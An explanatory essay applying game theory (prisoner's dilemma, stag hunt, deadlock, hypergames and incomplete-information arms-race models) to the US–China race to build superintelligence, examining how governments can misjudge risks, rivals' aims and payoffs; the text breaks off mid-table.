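# Believed and actual payoffs in the AI race

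## What is a race dilemma, and how can an actor be wrong about being in one?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable AI systems before a rival does. Participants usually defend racing by arguing that if they do not build such systems, their rivals will. This argument comes up most often about the United States and China, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of mental work. US president Donald Trump has described the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this line as part of an American narrative that the race has already begun.

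*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument behind the claim in order to dispute it. The argument is that the United States would fall behind in a contest for supremacy if it stopped while China continued. On this reasoning, each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both accept that continuing could end in catastrophe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reasoned this way when it warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

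The argument describes a prisoner's dilemma. It works only if the four possible outcomes have a particular order of value to each side. Some other orders also lead to a race.

### Four games

Game theory studies how the choices of separate agents combine into outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that none of the agents may have intended the result. The simplest model of a race has two players, each with two choices. A player can race, by building as fast as possible, or restrain itself, by slowing down and accepting limits. A payoff is how much an outcome is worth to a player, by that player's own aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the usual letters for the four payoffs: T for the "temptation" of racing alone, R for the "reward" of joint restraint, P for the "punishment" of a joint race, and S for the "sucker's"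 payoff of restraint alone. In each cell below, our payoff comes first and the rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | R, R | S, T |
| **We race** | T, S | P, P |

Only the order of the four payoffs matters for now, so 4 can stand for a player's best outcome and 1 for its worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
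|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the rival restrains itself: racing gives us 4 and restraint gives us 3. Suppose the rival races: racing gives 2 and restraint gives 1. Racing is better either way, and the rival can reason identically, so both race and both get 2. This joint race is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in the table, because from every other cell somebody gains by switching to racing. It is also Pareto-inferior to joint restraint. (An outcome is Pareto-inferior when another available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Here joint restraint would give both sides 3.)

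If joint restraint is worth more to each side than racing alone, the game becomes a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells the story behind the name. Hunters surround a stag, and if they all hold their places, they eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the others go hungry.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
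|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (4 against 3), while racing is still the best reply to racing (2 against 1). So there are two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. The joint race is again Pareto-inferior, but all that holds the two sides in it is each one's expectation that the other will race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read the usual way round, it would make restraint the best choice in every case, which is not what their text describes.)

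Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the rival does, and the joint race is the only equilibrium. But joint restraint would leave both sides worse off, so neither has cause to regret the race and there is no treaty worth signing. Oye counts a game as deadlock even if only one player prefers the joint race to joint restraint, because an agreement would offer that player nothing.

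That leaves the harmony game, in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. Any order with R > T and S > P qualifies, for instance R > T > S > P.

| Harmony | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A joint race is not an equilibrium here, because either side would gain by dropping out (2 instead of 1). The two sides end up in joint restraint without having to trust each other or negotiate. Oye's example is a pure economic liberal, who thinks open trade is best for a country whatever tariffs other countries charge. The AI counterpart would be a government that would rather lose the race than join it, because it thought a second racer would make the race too dangerous.

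Each of these orders differs from the next in a single comparison. Deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma when R rises above P, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when R rises above T, and a stag hunt becomes harmony when S rises above P. Bruns (2018) describes the change from prisoner's dilemma through stag hunt to harmony as a series of such swaps, with the aim of changing the rules of real situations. An actor who gets one of these comparisons wrong can also mistake one game for another.

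Watching the players doesn't show which game they are in either. Two sides race in the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock, and they may well race in a stag hunt. The slogan doesn't settle it, because "they will build it" can be true in all three. The games differ in whether the other side would still build it if it knew we had stopped. Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock on seeing a conflict, before puzzling over why the parties missed a common interest. This advice is useful for anyone who assumes that both sides in every race would be better off stopping.

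### How a player can be wrong about its own payoffs

A player's payoffs represent what it wants, counting everything that matters to it. So it is puzzling how a government could be wrong about its own payoffs in the way it can be wrong about Chinese chip factories.

The game theorist Ken Binmore's view of payoffs makes it very hard to see how an actor could be wrong about being in a race dilemma. As Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore treats a payoff as a record of choice, so racing has the higher payoff for a player because the player would choose it. On this view, a government that would race whatever it knew of the rival's choice has a higher payoff from racing and cannot be mistaken about that. Lehtinen objects that players in a game never get to choose among all the outcomes, and that an observer sees only the outcome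 they reach. In the AI case, nobody has offered Washington and Beijing a straight choice between joint restraint and a joint race, so their conduct cannot show which they prefer. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences and that the choices in the game do not define them. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, would drop the notion of revealed preference altogether.

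Binmore's own apparatus leaves room for error anyway. It contains actions, possible states of the world, and consequences, and what follows from an action depends on the state of the world. Wants attach to consequences. The cells of a race table are something else, namely pairs of choices, and what "both race" leads to depends on facts such as whether anyone can control a superintelligence and whether a lead in AI lasts. So an outcome has two values for the same actor:

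believed payoff of an outcome = Σ p(s) × u(consequence of the outcome in state s)

actual payoff of an outcome = u(consequence of the outcome in the true state)

Here u is the value the actor puts on a consequence, and p(s) is the probability it gives to state s of the world. (If the outcome is partly random even with full knowledge, the actual payoff is also an average, weighted by the true probabilities.) The same u appears in both lines, since the actor can be wrong about p without being wrong about what it wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likewise treats preferences and beliefs as separate inputs to a rational decision.

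An actor that underestimates the risk of catastrophe can mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, if no catastrophe occurs, a government values racing alone (T) at 10, joint restraint (R) at 6, a joint race (P) at 4 and restraint alone (S) at 0. It values a catastrophe at −40, and any race, by one side or both, causes one with probability q. Its expected payoffs are then T = 10 − 50q, R = 6, P = 4 − 44q and S = −40q. If the government believes q is 2%, it gets T = 9, R = 6, P ≈ 3.1 and S = −0.8, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is actually 10%, then T = 5, R = 6, P = −0.4 and S = −4, which is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at q = 8%, where T equals R. The government's aims are the same in both cases, but the low estimate leads it to race against a rival that it could have safely joined in restraint, if the rival's payoffs are like its own.

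An actor also has beliefs about its rival's payoffs, so the two sides in a race can each believe in a different payoff table. Game theorists call this a hypergame. The introductory post *hypergames 101* points out that a hypergame can look exactly like an ordinary game to each player, so a player can be in one without knowing it.

### Four things to misjudge

An actor in an AI race can misjudge what each outcome would bring, what the rival wants, how far along the rival is, and what the rival believes about the actor.

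Trump's line about winning is a claim about what the winner would gain. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if the gain in power came suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and if it could defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts it could defeat nuclear deterrents, because he thinks countermeasures could hold off even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, racing alone is worth less than Trump supposes. Actors can misjudge the danger just as easily. Roussel and colleagues, whose model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, stress that states act on how bad they think losing control of AI would be, regardless of how bad it would actually be.

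A short time horizon can produce the same kind of mistake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development each round. The payoffs of a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is deadlock, so a player who looked only at the next round would see no common interest in safety. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, and two who never do can expect (1 − p) × 68 each, where p is the risk they have built up. The safe pair does better once p passes 9/68, or about 13%.

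The United States could also be wrong about what China wants. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. As evidence that it is, the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is fairly weak evidence about a government's aims. How much an error about China matters depends on the payoffs of the side that makes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for racing requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so an American government with those payoffs would race whatever it thought of China. If its payoffs are those of a stag hunt, its choice depends on what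 it expects China to do. If it believes that China will race regardless, it will race too, to get P instead of S. When both sides wrongly believe this about each other, they are in what the psychologist Scott Plous called a perceptual dilemma.

An actor can also be wrong about its rival's position. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the gap between the two sides changes the game itself. Near parity, each side's fear that the other will get there first tends to outweigh its fear of catastrophe, and both race. A side with a long lead may find it rational to pause if it thinks the cost of losing control is high enough. An American government that believed Chinese developers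 were a few weeks behind, when they were really a year behind, might therefore think it had no time to pause when it had plenty. The trailing side can also err by racing for a chance to get ahead that does not exist.

The fourth error is a false higher-order belief, meaning a belief about what the rival believes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Many American readers probably took this as a plan to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman think that such language gives the Chinese and Russian states clear reason to fear for their security. An American official who assumed that Beijing saw the plan as defensive would probably mistake a Chinese build-up driven by fear for one driven by ambition. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that China, which may not be racing now, could feel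 compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

A race may be a structural risk, meaning one that arises because a technology changes incentives, not mainly because of a malfunction or a malicious user. These distinctions matter for policy because it needs to change actors' incentives if the dilemma is real, but their beliefs if they are mistaken about being in one.

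## How can two sides race when both would rather not?

It would be hard to explain why two sides in a stag hunt raced if each knew that the other liked joint restraint best, and knew that the other knew the same about it. During the Cold War, the political scientist Robert Jervis and the psychologist Scott Plous studied this puzzle with nuclear weapons in mind, and looked for the answer mainly in how rivals misjudge each other. Economists later showed that a small doubt can be enough to cause a race, even if neither side misjudges anything.

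### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the large navy Britain needed before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

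Distrust can start a race that neither side wants. In a stag hunt, a hunter who wants the stag may still suspect that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. Voicing that suspicion gives everyone who hears it a new reason to leave. Unlike hunters, states must also consider who might govern their rivals in ten years, because a government that sincerely prefers restraint today cannot bind its successors.

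Officials can also overlook joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) and recommended building, without mentioning the outcome in which neither built. People who argue for an AI race usually leave out the same outcome when they compare only falling behind with keeping up.

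### How much fear it takes

To choose between racing and restraint in a stag hunt, a state has to estimate how likely the rival is to restrain itself. The order of the payoffs is no longer enough for this, and their sizes start to matter. Suppose that R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and let p be the chance that the rival races. Then:

value of restraint = 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

value of racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

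Restraint is better only while p is below one third. A government that puts p at 40% will race (2.6 against 2.4), even though it thinks that the rival will probably hold back and even though it likes joint restraint best. For any stag hunt, the tipping point is

p* = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Here R − T is what we gain from restraint if the rival also restrains itself, and P − S is what we lose from it if the rival races. If we lower S from 0 to −8 and leave the rest alone, the tipping point falls from one third to one eleventh, or about 9%. Jervis thinks fear of restraining while the rival races drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Even a hunter who prefers stag and trusts the others is likely to take the rabbit if going without a meal today means starving. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

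So an American official's estimate of S can matter as much as their opinion of China. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, is assuming a very low S, and then even a slight suspicion of the rival is enough to justify racing.

The suspicion need not be that the rival is hostile, either. Go back to the original payoffs, and suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the rival is a committed hawk, who will race whatever we do. Otherwise it has the same payoffs as we do. If we were sure that a peaceful rival would restrain itself, p would be 10% and we would restrain ourselves too. But a peaceful rival restrains itself only if it puts the chance of *our* racing below one third, and we cannot see what it thinks of us. If we give a 30% chance to its expecting the worst, then

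p = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37

and we race, against a rival that we consider 90% likely to be peaceful. (Any figure above about 26% would have done it.)

The rival can also reason its way to racing. Suppose that it is peaceful and is certain that we are too. It still does not know whether we know what it thinks. If it sees a 40% chance that we have gone through the calculation above and decided to race, then its p is 40%, which is above the one-third threshold, so it races as well. Both sides then race even though neither thought the other was a hawk. This could happen even if there were no hawks, because we would race if we saw more than a one-third chance that a peaceful rival expects us to.

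### Spirals and deterrence

If fear of the rival drives the race, a government needs to know whether a show of strength will calm the rival or frighten it. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models with opposite answers. In the deterrence model, which draws on the Second World War, the danger is an aggressor who doubts that other states will fight and reads their offers of compromise as weakness, so those states should be firm. In the spiral model, which draws on the First World War, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other for a menace. Each relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears, and neglects conciliation.

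Jervis thinks that people who argue over these models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants. In terms of the four games, the deterrence model fits a rival that would race whatever the other side did, and the spiral model fits a rival in a stag hunt. Two people could accept both models and still recommend opposite policies if one thinks Beijing wants to dominate and the other thinks it fears American domination.

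A build-up on both sides also does not show that the spiral model is right. The United States and Japan exchanged escalating threats through the 1930s, and misperceptions were common. But Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow that dominance, so the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict. As for the wars behind the models, Jervis thinks that the Second World War would have come even if both sides had understood each other, and that the powers may have judged each other's intentions roughly accurately before 1914.

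Sensible leaders can still end up in a spiral. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model, since a build-up that makes one side safer really can endanger the other. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and counts any conflict that feeds itself as one. He separates three types, with different causes and solutions. In the type caused by the security dilemma, states choose their protective measures knowing what they are doing.

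But Jervis also thinks that leaders make errors, and that they overestimate the hostility of other states more often than they underestimate it. Leaders want to think well of themselves, so they fail to notice how their actions look to others. If their aims are peaceful, they assume that the rival knows this. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of Soviet aggression.

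Arming also looks cheap to a government that thinks this way. Richard Perle, who served as an assistant secretary of defense, once argued for building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt. If the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted some money. Perle left out the possibility that the weapons would frighten a peaceful rival into arming.

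Threatening acts also attract more attention than friendly ones. A crisis or a new missile is dramatic, while a withdrawal can look like nothing happening. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in Washington. Leaders even find threats in behaviour that Jervis thinks a neutral observer would call partly cooperative. His example is how John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, viewed the Soviet arms cuts of the mid-1950s.

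Jervis also held that governments see a rival as more unified than it is. They know how much bargaining, confusion and disobedience goes into their own policy, but they see only the finished product of the rival's and look for a single plan behind it. They can then mistake one official's speech or one company's investment for national strategy, and Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence is easy to misread this way.

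The evidence for these habits comes mostly from diplomatic cases, which Jervis says are hard to interpret. Scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so nobody knows whether states that get along see each other any more accurately. A state's true intentions may stay unclear even after its archives open. A leader who wrongly thought a rival was probably aggressive may still have judged the odds correctly. Some suspicion may also be sensible. If being caught out would be far worse than an unnecessary race, then under the formula for p*, a government should race even at a fairly low p, which will look like paranoia from outside. It is reasonable to expect Washington and Beijing to err towards fear, but we can't estimate from these cases by how much.

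Beliefs about the rival may not drive the race at all. In *Psychology and Security*, a later essay on his own career, Jervis suggests that states "may be reacting more to themselves than to others". Interest groups, bureaucracies and a leader's wish to stay in power may produce a build-up that the leader sincerely describes as a response to the enemy. Deterrence theory and the security dilemma would then both be wrong about what causes the race. Jervis also doubts that a more conciliatory American policy would have ended the Cold War sooner. He believes Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence as long as the United States stayed capitalist and they saw opportunities.

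### The perceptual dilemma

Plous (1985) thought that misperception caused the nuclear arms race, and tried to show this in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* by finding out how each side valued the four outcomes. He used survey data from the United States Senate and from a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians. He concluded that both countries most wanted joint disarmament, but that each wrongly believed the other most wanted to arm alone.

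We can write this as a pair of tables. The numbers here are only ranks, with our payoff first.

| The game as we see it | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

We have the payoffs of a stag hunt but think the rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma. We therefore expect the rival to race, so our best response is to race too.

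| The game as the rival sees it | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The rival makes the same mistake about us and races for the same reason. Neither table shows the actual game, which is an ordinary stag hunt.

This is a hypergame, an idea that the operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced in the 1970s. The mistake in these tables persists because each side expects the other to race and then sees it do so, which gives neither side a reason to doubt its own table.

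Hypergames can also have more layers, which cover what each player believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose we discover the rival's real payoffs but also learn that it still takes us for a hawk. We now know that it is arming out of fear, but we also know that it will race, and our best reply to a race is still to race. To get out, we would have to change the rival's beliefs about us as well as our own beliefs about the rival.

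Plous (1987), which has the same title as his 1985 article, tested one way of doing this in an experiment. Some subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and others played a perceptual dilemma. The opponent followed one of two strategies. Under "Status Quo", it matched the subject's behaviour. Under "Disarmament Initiatives", it first cooperated unconditionally and then began to match.

Simple matching kept the competition going in both games, along with competitive attitudes and emotions. This makes sense if subjects start out expecting the worst, because they compete, the opponent matches them, and they see what they expected. The cooperative opening drew more cooperation from subjects in the perceptual dilemma than from those in the prisoner's dilemma. That also fits the payoff tables, since evidence that the rival will hold back makes holding back the better choice in a stag hunt, but in a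 one-shot prisoner's dilemma it only makes racing look safer. The experiment shows how people behave when a researcher gives them one of these games, but it can't show which game the superpowers were playing.

Plous needed the survey for that, and politicians have good reasons to answer such a survey dishonestly, because joint disarmament is the respectable thing to want. A senator who would have liked America to arm alone might not have written this on a form. Public declarations are even less trustworthy, because politicians make them to impress people. Jervis warns that professed beliefs are often rationalisations, though he also thinks scholars too easily assume they can see through them. The Soviet half of the finding is weaker still because it depends partly on stand-ins.

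Plous's experiment suggests a way to test for a perceptual dilemma without relying on what politicians say. A government could make a generous first move and watch the response, which should be more cooperative if both sides are in a perceptual dilemma than if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is also weaker for the other half of the survey, because senators had an obvious motive to flatter themselves but less reason to lie about what they thought the Soviets wanted.

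Around 1990, Australian federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, soldiers and peace activists answered questions about the two superpowers. They described the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma more often than as the perceptual dilemma Plous saw, and many thought both countries aggressive. They may have been right, or they may have misjudged both countries in the way that, according to Plous, each country misjudged the other. Outsiders' opinions are weak evidence of what Washington and Moscow wanted. Plous returned to the question after the Cold War in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), still treating it as a choice between the two dilemmas.

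### A race without a mistake

A player in a hypergame can be certain of something false, whereas players in the economist John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, from the late 1960s, know that they are unsure. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs. It knows its own type but only the probability of each type the rival might be. In equilibrium, every type makes its best choice given those probabilities and what the rival's types will do.

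Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, used a game of this kind to show that two peaceful states can be certain to race even if each thinks the other is extremely unlikely to be a hawk. Two players simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player who builds pays a cost c, and gains a small advantage μ if the other did not build. A player who holds back while the other builds loses d. So R = 0, T = μ − c, P = −c and S = −d. Each player knows its own c but not the other's. For most types, c is larger than μ and smaller than d, which makes the game a stag hunt. A committed hawk is a player whose c is below μ, and who therefore builds whatever the other does.

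Some numbers show what happens. Let d = 10 and μ = 0.4, and let each player's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Hawks are the types with a cost below 0.4, which is 5% of them. If p is the chance that the rival builds, then building pays for any type whose cost is below

(1 − p)μ + pd

With p at 5%, this comes to 0.38 + 0.5 = 0.88. Types with a cost between 0.4 and 0.88 are not hawks, but they will build because the rival might be one, which brings the share of builders to 11%. Every player now faces an 11% chance that the rival builds, and this raises the cutoff to about 1.46 and the share to 18%. In the following steps the share rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and after that everyone builds.

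These are steps in reasoning, so they can all happen before anyone has built a weapon. Suppose two players each have a cost of 6. Joint restraint is worth 0 to each of them, building alone −5.6, and a joint race −6. Both still build, even though each correctly puts the chance that the other is a hawk at 5%.

Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders fail to understand them, but in this game the players race because they fully understand the spiral.

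The result depends on several conditions. Every type must prefer building to being the only one without the weapons, so the highest possible cost has to be below d. There must also be enough types at each low level of cost to carry the fear on to the next. If F(c) is the chance that a player's cost is c or less, Baliga and Sjöström require

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c

and call this the multiplier condition. If it holds, then any μ above zero makes a race certain, however rare the hawks are. An even spread of costs satisfies it. It fails if low costs are rare enough. For example, if the chance of a cost below x were (x/8)² in the game above, then 0.25% of types would be hawks and the fear would spread to only about 0.3%. The small number of hawks is not what stops it, because with evenly spread costs even 0.25% would have spread to everyone.

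The players must also be quite uncertain about each other, so their costs must be private, unrelated and vary a good deal. If each player were nearly sure that the other's cost was close to some known value between μ and d, joint restraint would survive as an equilibrium. The distrust must also be mutual, because the chain would break if one side's cost became public. In the example, both sides could then settle on restraint whenever the published cost was above 0.88 (an 89% chance), unless the other side turned out to be a hawk.

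An earlier model by Andrew Kydd had only greedy states and states that wanted security, with nothing in between. Baliga and Sjöström point out that rare greedy states could not start a chain reaction in that model. The same is true of the one-third example, where a 10% chance of a hawk was not enough to make a peaceful side race because every peaceful side had the same tipping point, well above 10%. A peaceful side raced only when it also had a separate doubt about what the rival thought of it. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, this doubt arises by itself, because there is always some type that is only slightly less inclined to build than the one before.

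An AI race may not meet all these conditions. The model treats the players' costs as unrelated, but the danger of superintelligence depends mostly on the technology and is the same for both sides. Baliga and Sjöström expect the result to hold even if part of the cost is shared, provided that the players still differ enough in other ways. Washington and Beijing probably differ in ways that are hard to see from outside, such as how much a leader cares about prestige or has to please a particular constituency. An AI race is less likely to meet the condition on the highest cost. A government that would rather lose the race than join it, as in the harmony game, has a cost above d and will never build. If each side might be such a government, a race is no longer certain.

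Baliga and Sjöström also found an equilibrium in which talking helps the two players avoid a race. The difficulty is that every type, hawks included, wants the other side to hold back, so every type has a motive to call itself peaceful and can do so freely. The economist Robert Aumann argued that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, each player announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing. The types with high costs say "Dove" and mean it. The types most inclined to build, including the real hawks, also say "Dove", because they want to catch the other side unarmed. Only the types in between say "Hawk".

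The moderately tough types say "Hawk" because they care most about matching the other side, and saying it lets them know what the other side will do. If both sides say "Hawk", neither builds, since each has learned that the other is tough but not committed to building. If only one says "Hawk", both build. If both say "Dove", the sincere doves hold back and accept a small risk that the other is lying. The risk is small enough to accept because the moderately tough types have said "Hawk" instead, and without them fear cannot spread step by step from the toughest types to the sincere doves. If hawks are rare enough, nearly every meeting is between two sincere doves, and the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

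This equilibrium is not guaranteed, since the players can always ignore each other's announcements. It also depends on most types being in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk is useless because each side would race even if it believed the other.

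## Are the stakes of the AI race those of a prisoner's dilemma?

Announcing peaceful intentions is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters whether Washington and Beijing are in one. We can't tell from their conduct, since they might race in several different games. But a race could end in victory, defeat, or a catastrophe for both sides, and we can ask how likely and how good or bad each outcome would have to be to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

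### From three outcomes to four payoffs

Suppose that two countries could each build superintelligence. Winning the race is worth W to a country, losing it is worth L, and a catastrophe in which humans lose control of the AI is worth D. As before, q is the chance of catastrophe, which here means the chance that the winner's AI escapes control. We measure everything from the world as it is, so joint restraint is worth 0. A country that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. The four payoffs are then

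R = 0

T = (1 − q)W + qD

S = (1 − q)L + qD

P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

The same term, qD, appears in the last three because an escaped AI would be as bad for the loser as for the winner. If a country would rather win than lose, T is above P and P is above S, so racing is always the best reply to racing. What remains open is where R falls in that order. Racing alone beats joint restraint if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. This is the same as

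q < q* = W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q*, provided that P is negative, and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q* is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, q* is 10%. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about both the danger and the value of winning. For example, someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good can make that claim only if they put the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

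L does not appear in q* because q* comes from comparing the two outcomes in which the rival has stopped, and a rival that has stopped can't win. People usually defend racing by saying how terrible it would be to lose, but that fear instead affects how much a country has to trust its rival before it will hold back in a stag hunt. A worse defeat raises P − S, the loss from holding back while the rival races, and so lowers the tipping point p*.

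Suppose a country values winning the race at 1, catastrophe at −9 and mutual restraint at 0. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if one or both countries race. If catastrophe is avoided, a country that races alone wins, and two that race are equally likely to win. If a country values losing at −1, it holds back as long as it puts the chance of the rival racing below 56%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe (−9), it holds back only when it puts that chance below 20%.

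Crossing q* also changes less than the names "prisoner's dilemma" and "stag hunt" suggest. With L back at −1 and q at 11%, just over the threshold, the tipping point is about 10%. The game is then technically a stag hunt, but a country would have to be about 90% sure that its rival would stay out of the race before staying out itself.

The threshold makes it hard to argue both that the United States must race purely in self-defence and that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept the self-defence motive, assuming that states want to survive and don't care about dominating others. For such a state, winning is worth little more than the absence of a threat, which it would also have under joint restraint. W and q* are then both close to 0, and the game is a stag hunt at any noticeable level of danger. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even against a rival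 it knew had stopped. That may well describe the Trump administration, which according to Rendall and colleagues has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

A purely defensive state can still decide to race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally bad, and cares about nothing else. Building carries a 10% risk of one of these outcomes and holding back carries a 20% risk, so it builds. But it would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would build whatever it expected China to do.

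### What happens if the assumptions change

The model gives each side an even chance in a joint race. Suppose instead that one country has a 90% chance of winning, with W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and q = 2%. The threshold q* stays where it was, but P rises to about 0.6 for the favourite, which is above R. The favourite is in deadlock and has no use for a treaty, while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and would like one. (A country that merely overrates its chances will believe that it is in deadlock too.)

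Assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W) can also hide a deadlock. If L is −0.5 and q is 2%, then P is about 0.07, so an even race is worth slightly more than joint restraint. A treaty offers less to a country that fears defeat less. Those who want an agreement with China therefore have some reason to hope that the US government takes the prospect of a Chinese victory seriously.

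The assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe matters more. Suppose the loser's AI could also escape and do just as much damage, and each AI has an independent 20% chance of escaping. A joint race then has a 36% chance of ending in catastrophe. With W = 1 and L = −1 again, P falls to −3.24, below S at −2.6, and the game becomes harmony. A country would do better to stay out even if its rival raced. If the second AI added 8 percentage points of risk instead of 16, the total would be 28%, and joining the race would still be slightly better than staying out (−2.52 against −2.6).

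Lower risks can produce the game of chicken, in which each side would like to race but would back down if it were sure that the other would race. For example, if the risk is 8% with one racer and 20% with two, T is 0.2, R is 0, S is −1.64 and P is −1.8.

We can ignore the second AI only if we assume that the first superintelligence could stop every later one, which is close to assuming a decisive strategic advantage. So anyone who doubts that the winner would dominate everybody else should also doubt that the winner could make the loser's AI harmless.

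Joint restraint could be worth more than 0, because countries that wait can build the technology later and more safely. It could also be worth less, because they give up its benefits in the meantime, or because somebody else eventually builds it on cheaper hardware. If joint restraint is worth R, the threshold is (W − R) / (W + |D|). In the example, R = 0.5 lowers it from 10% to 5%, and R = −0.3 raises it to 13%.

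### Two countries that disagree about the danger

So far both countries have used the same q. Suppose now that they agree on the values of the outcomes (W = 1, L = −1, D = −9), but one country is optimistic and puts q at 2%, while the other is pessimistic and puts it at 20%.

| Payoff | Optimist (q = 2%) | Pessimist (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (racing alone) | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| **R** (joint restraint) | 0 | 0 |
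| **P** (joint race) | −0.18 | −1.80 |
| **S** (restraint alone) | −1.16 | −2.60 |

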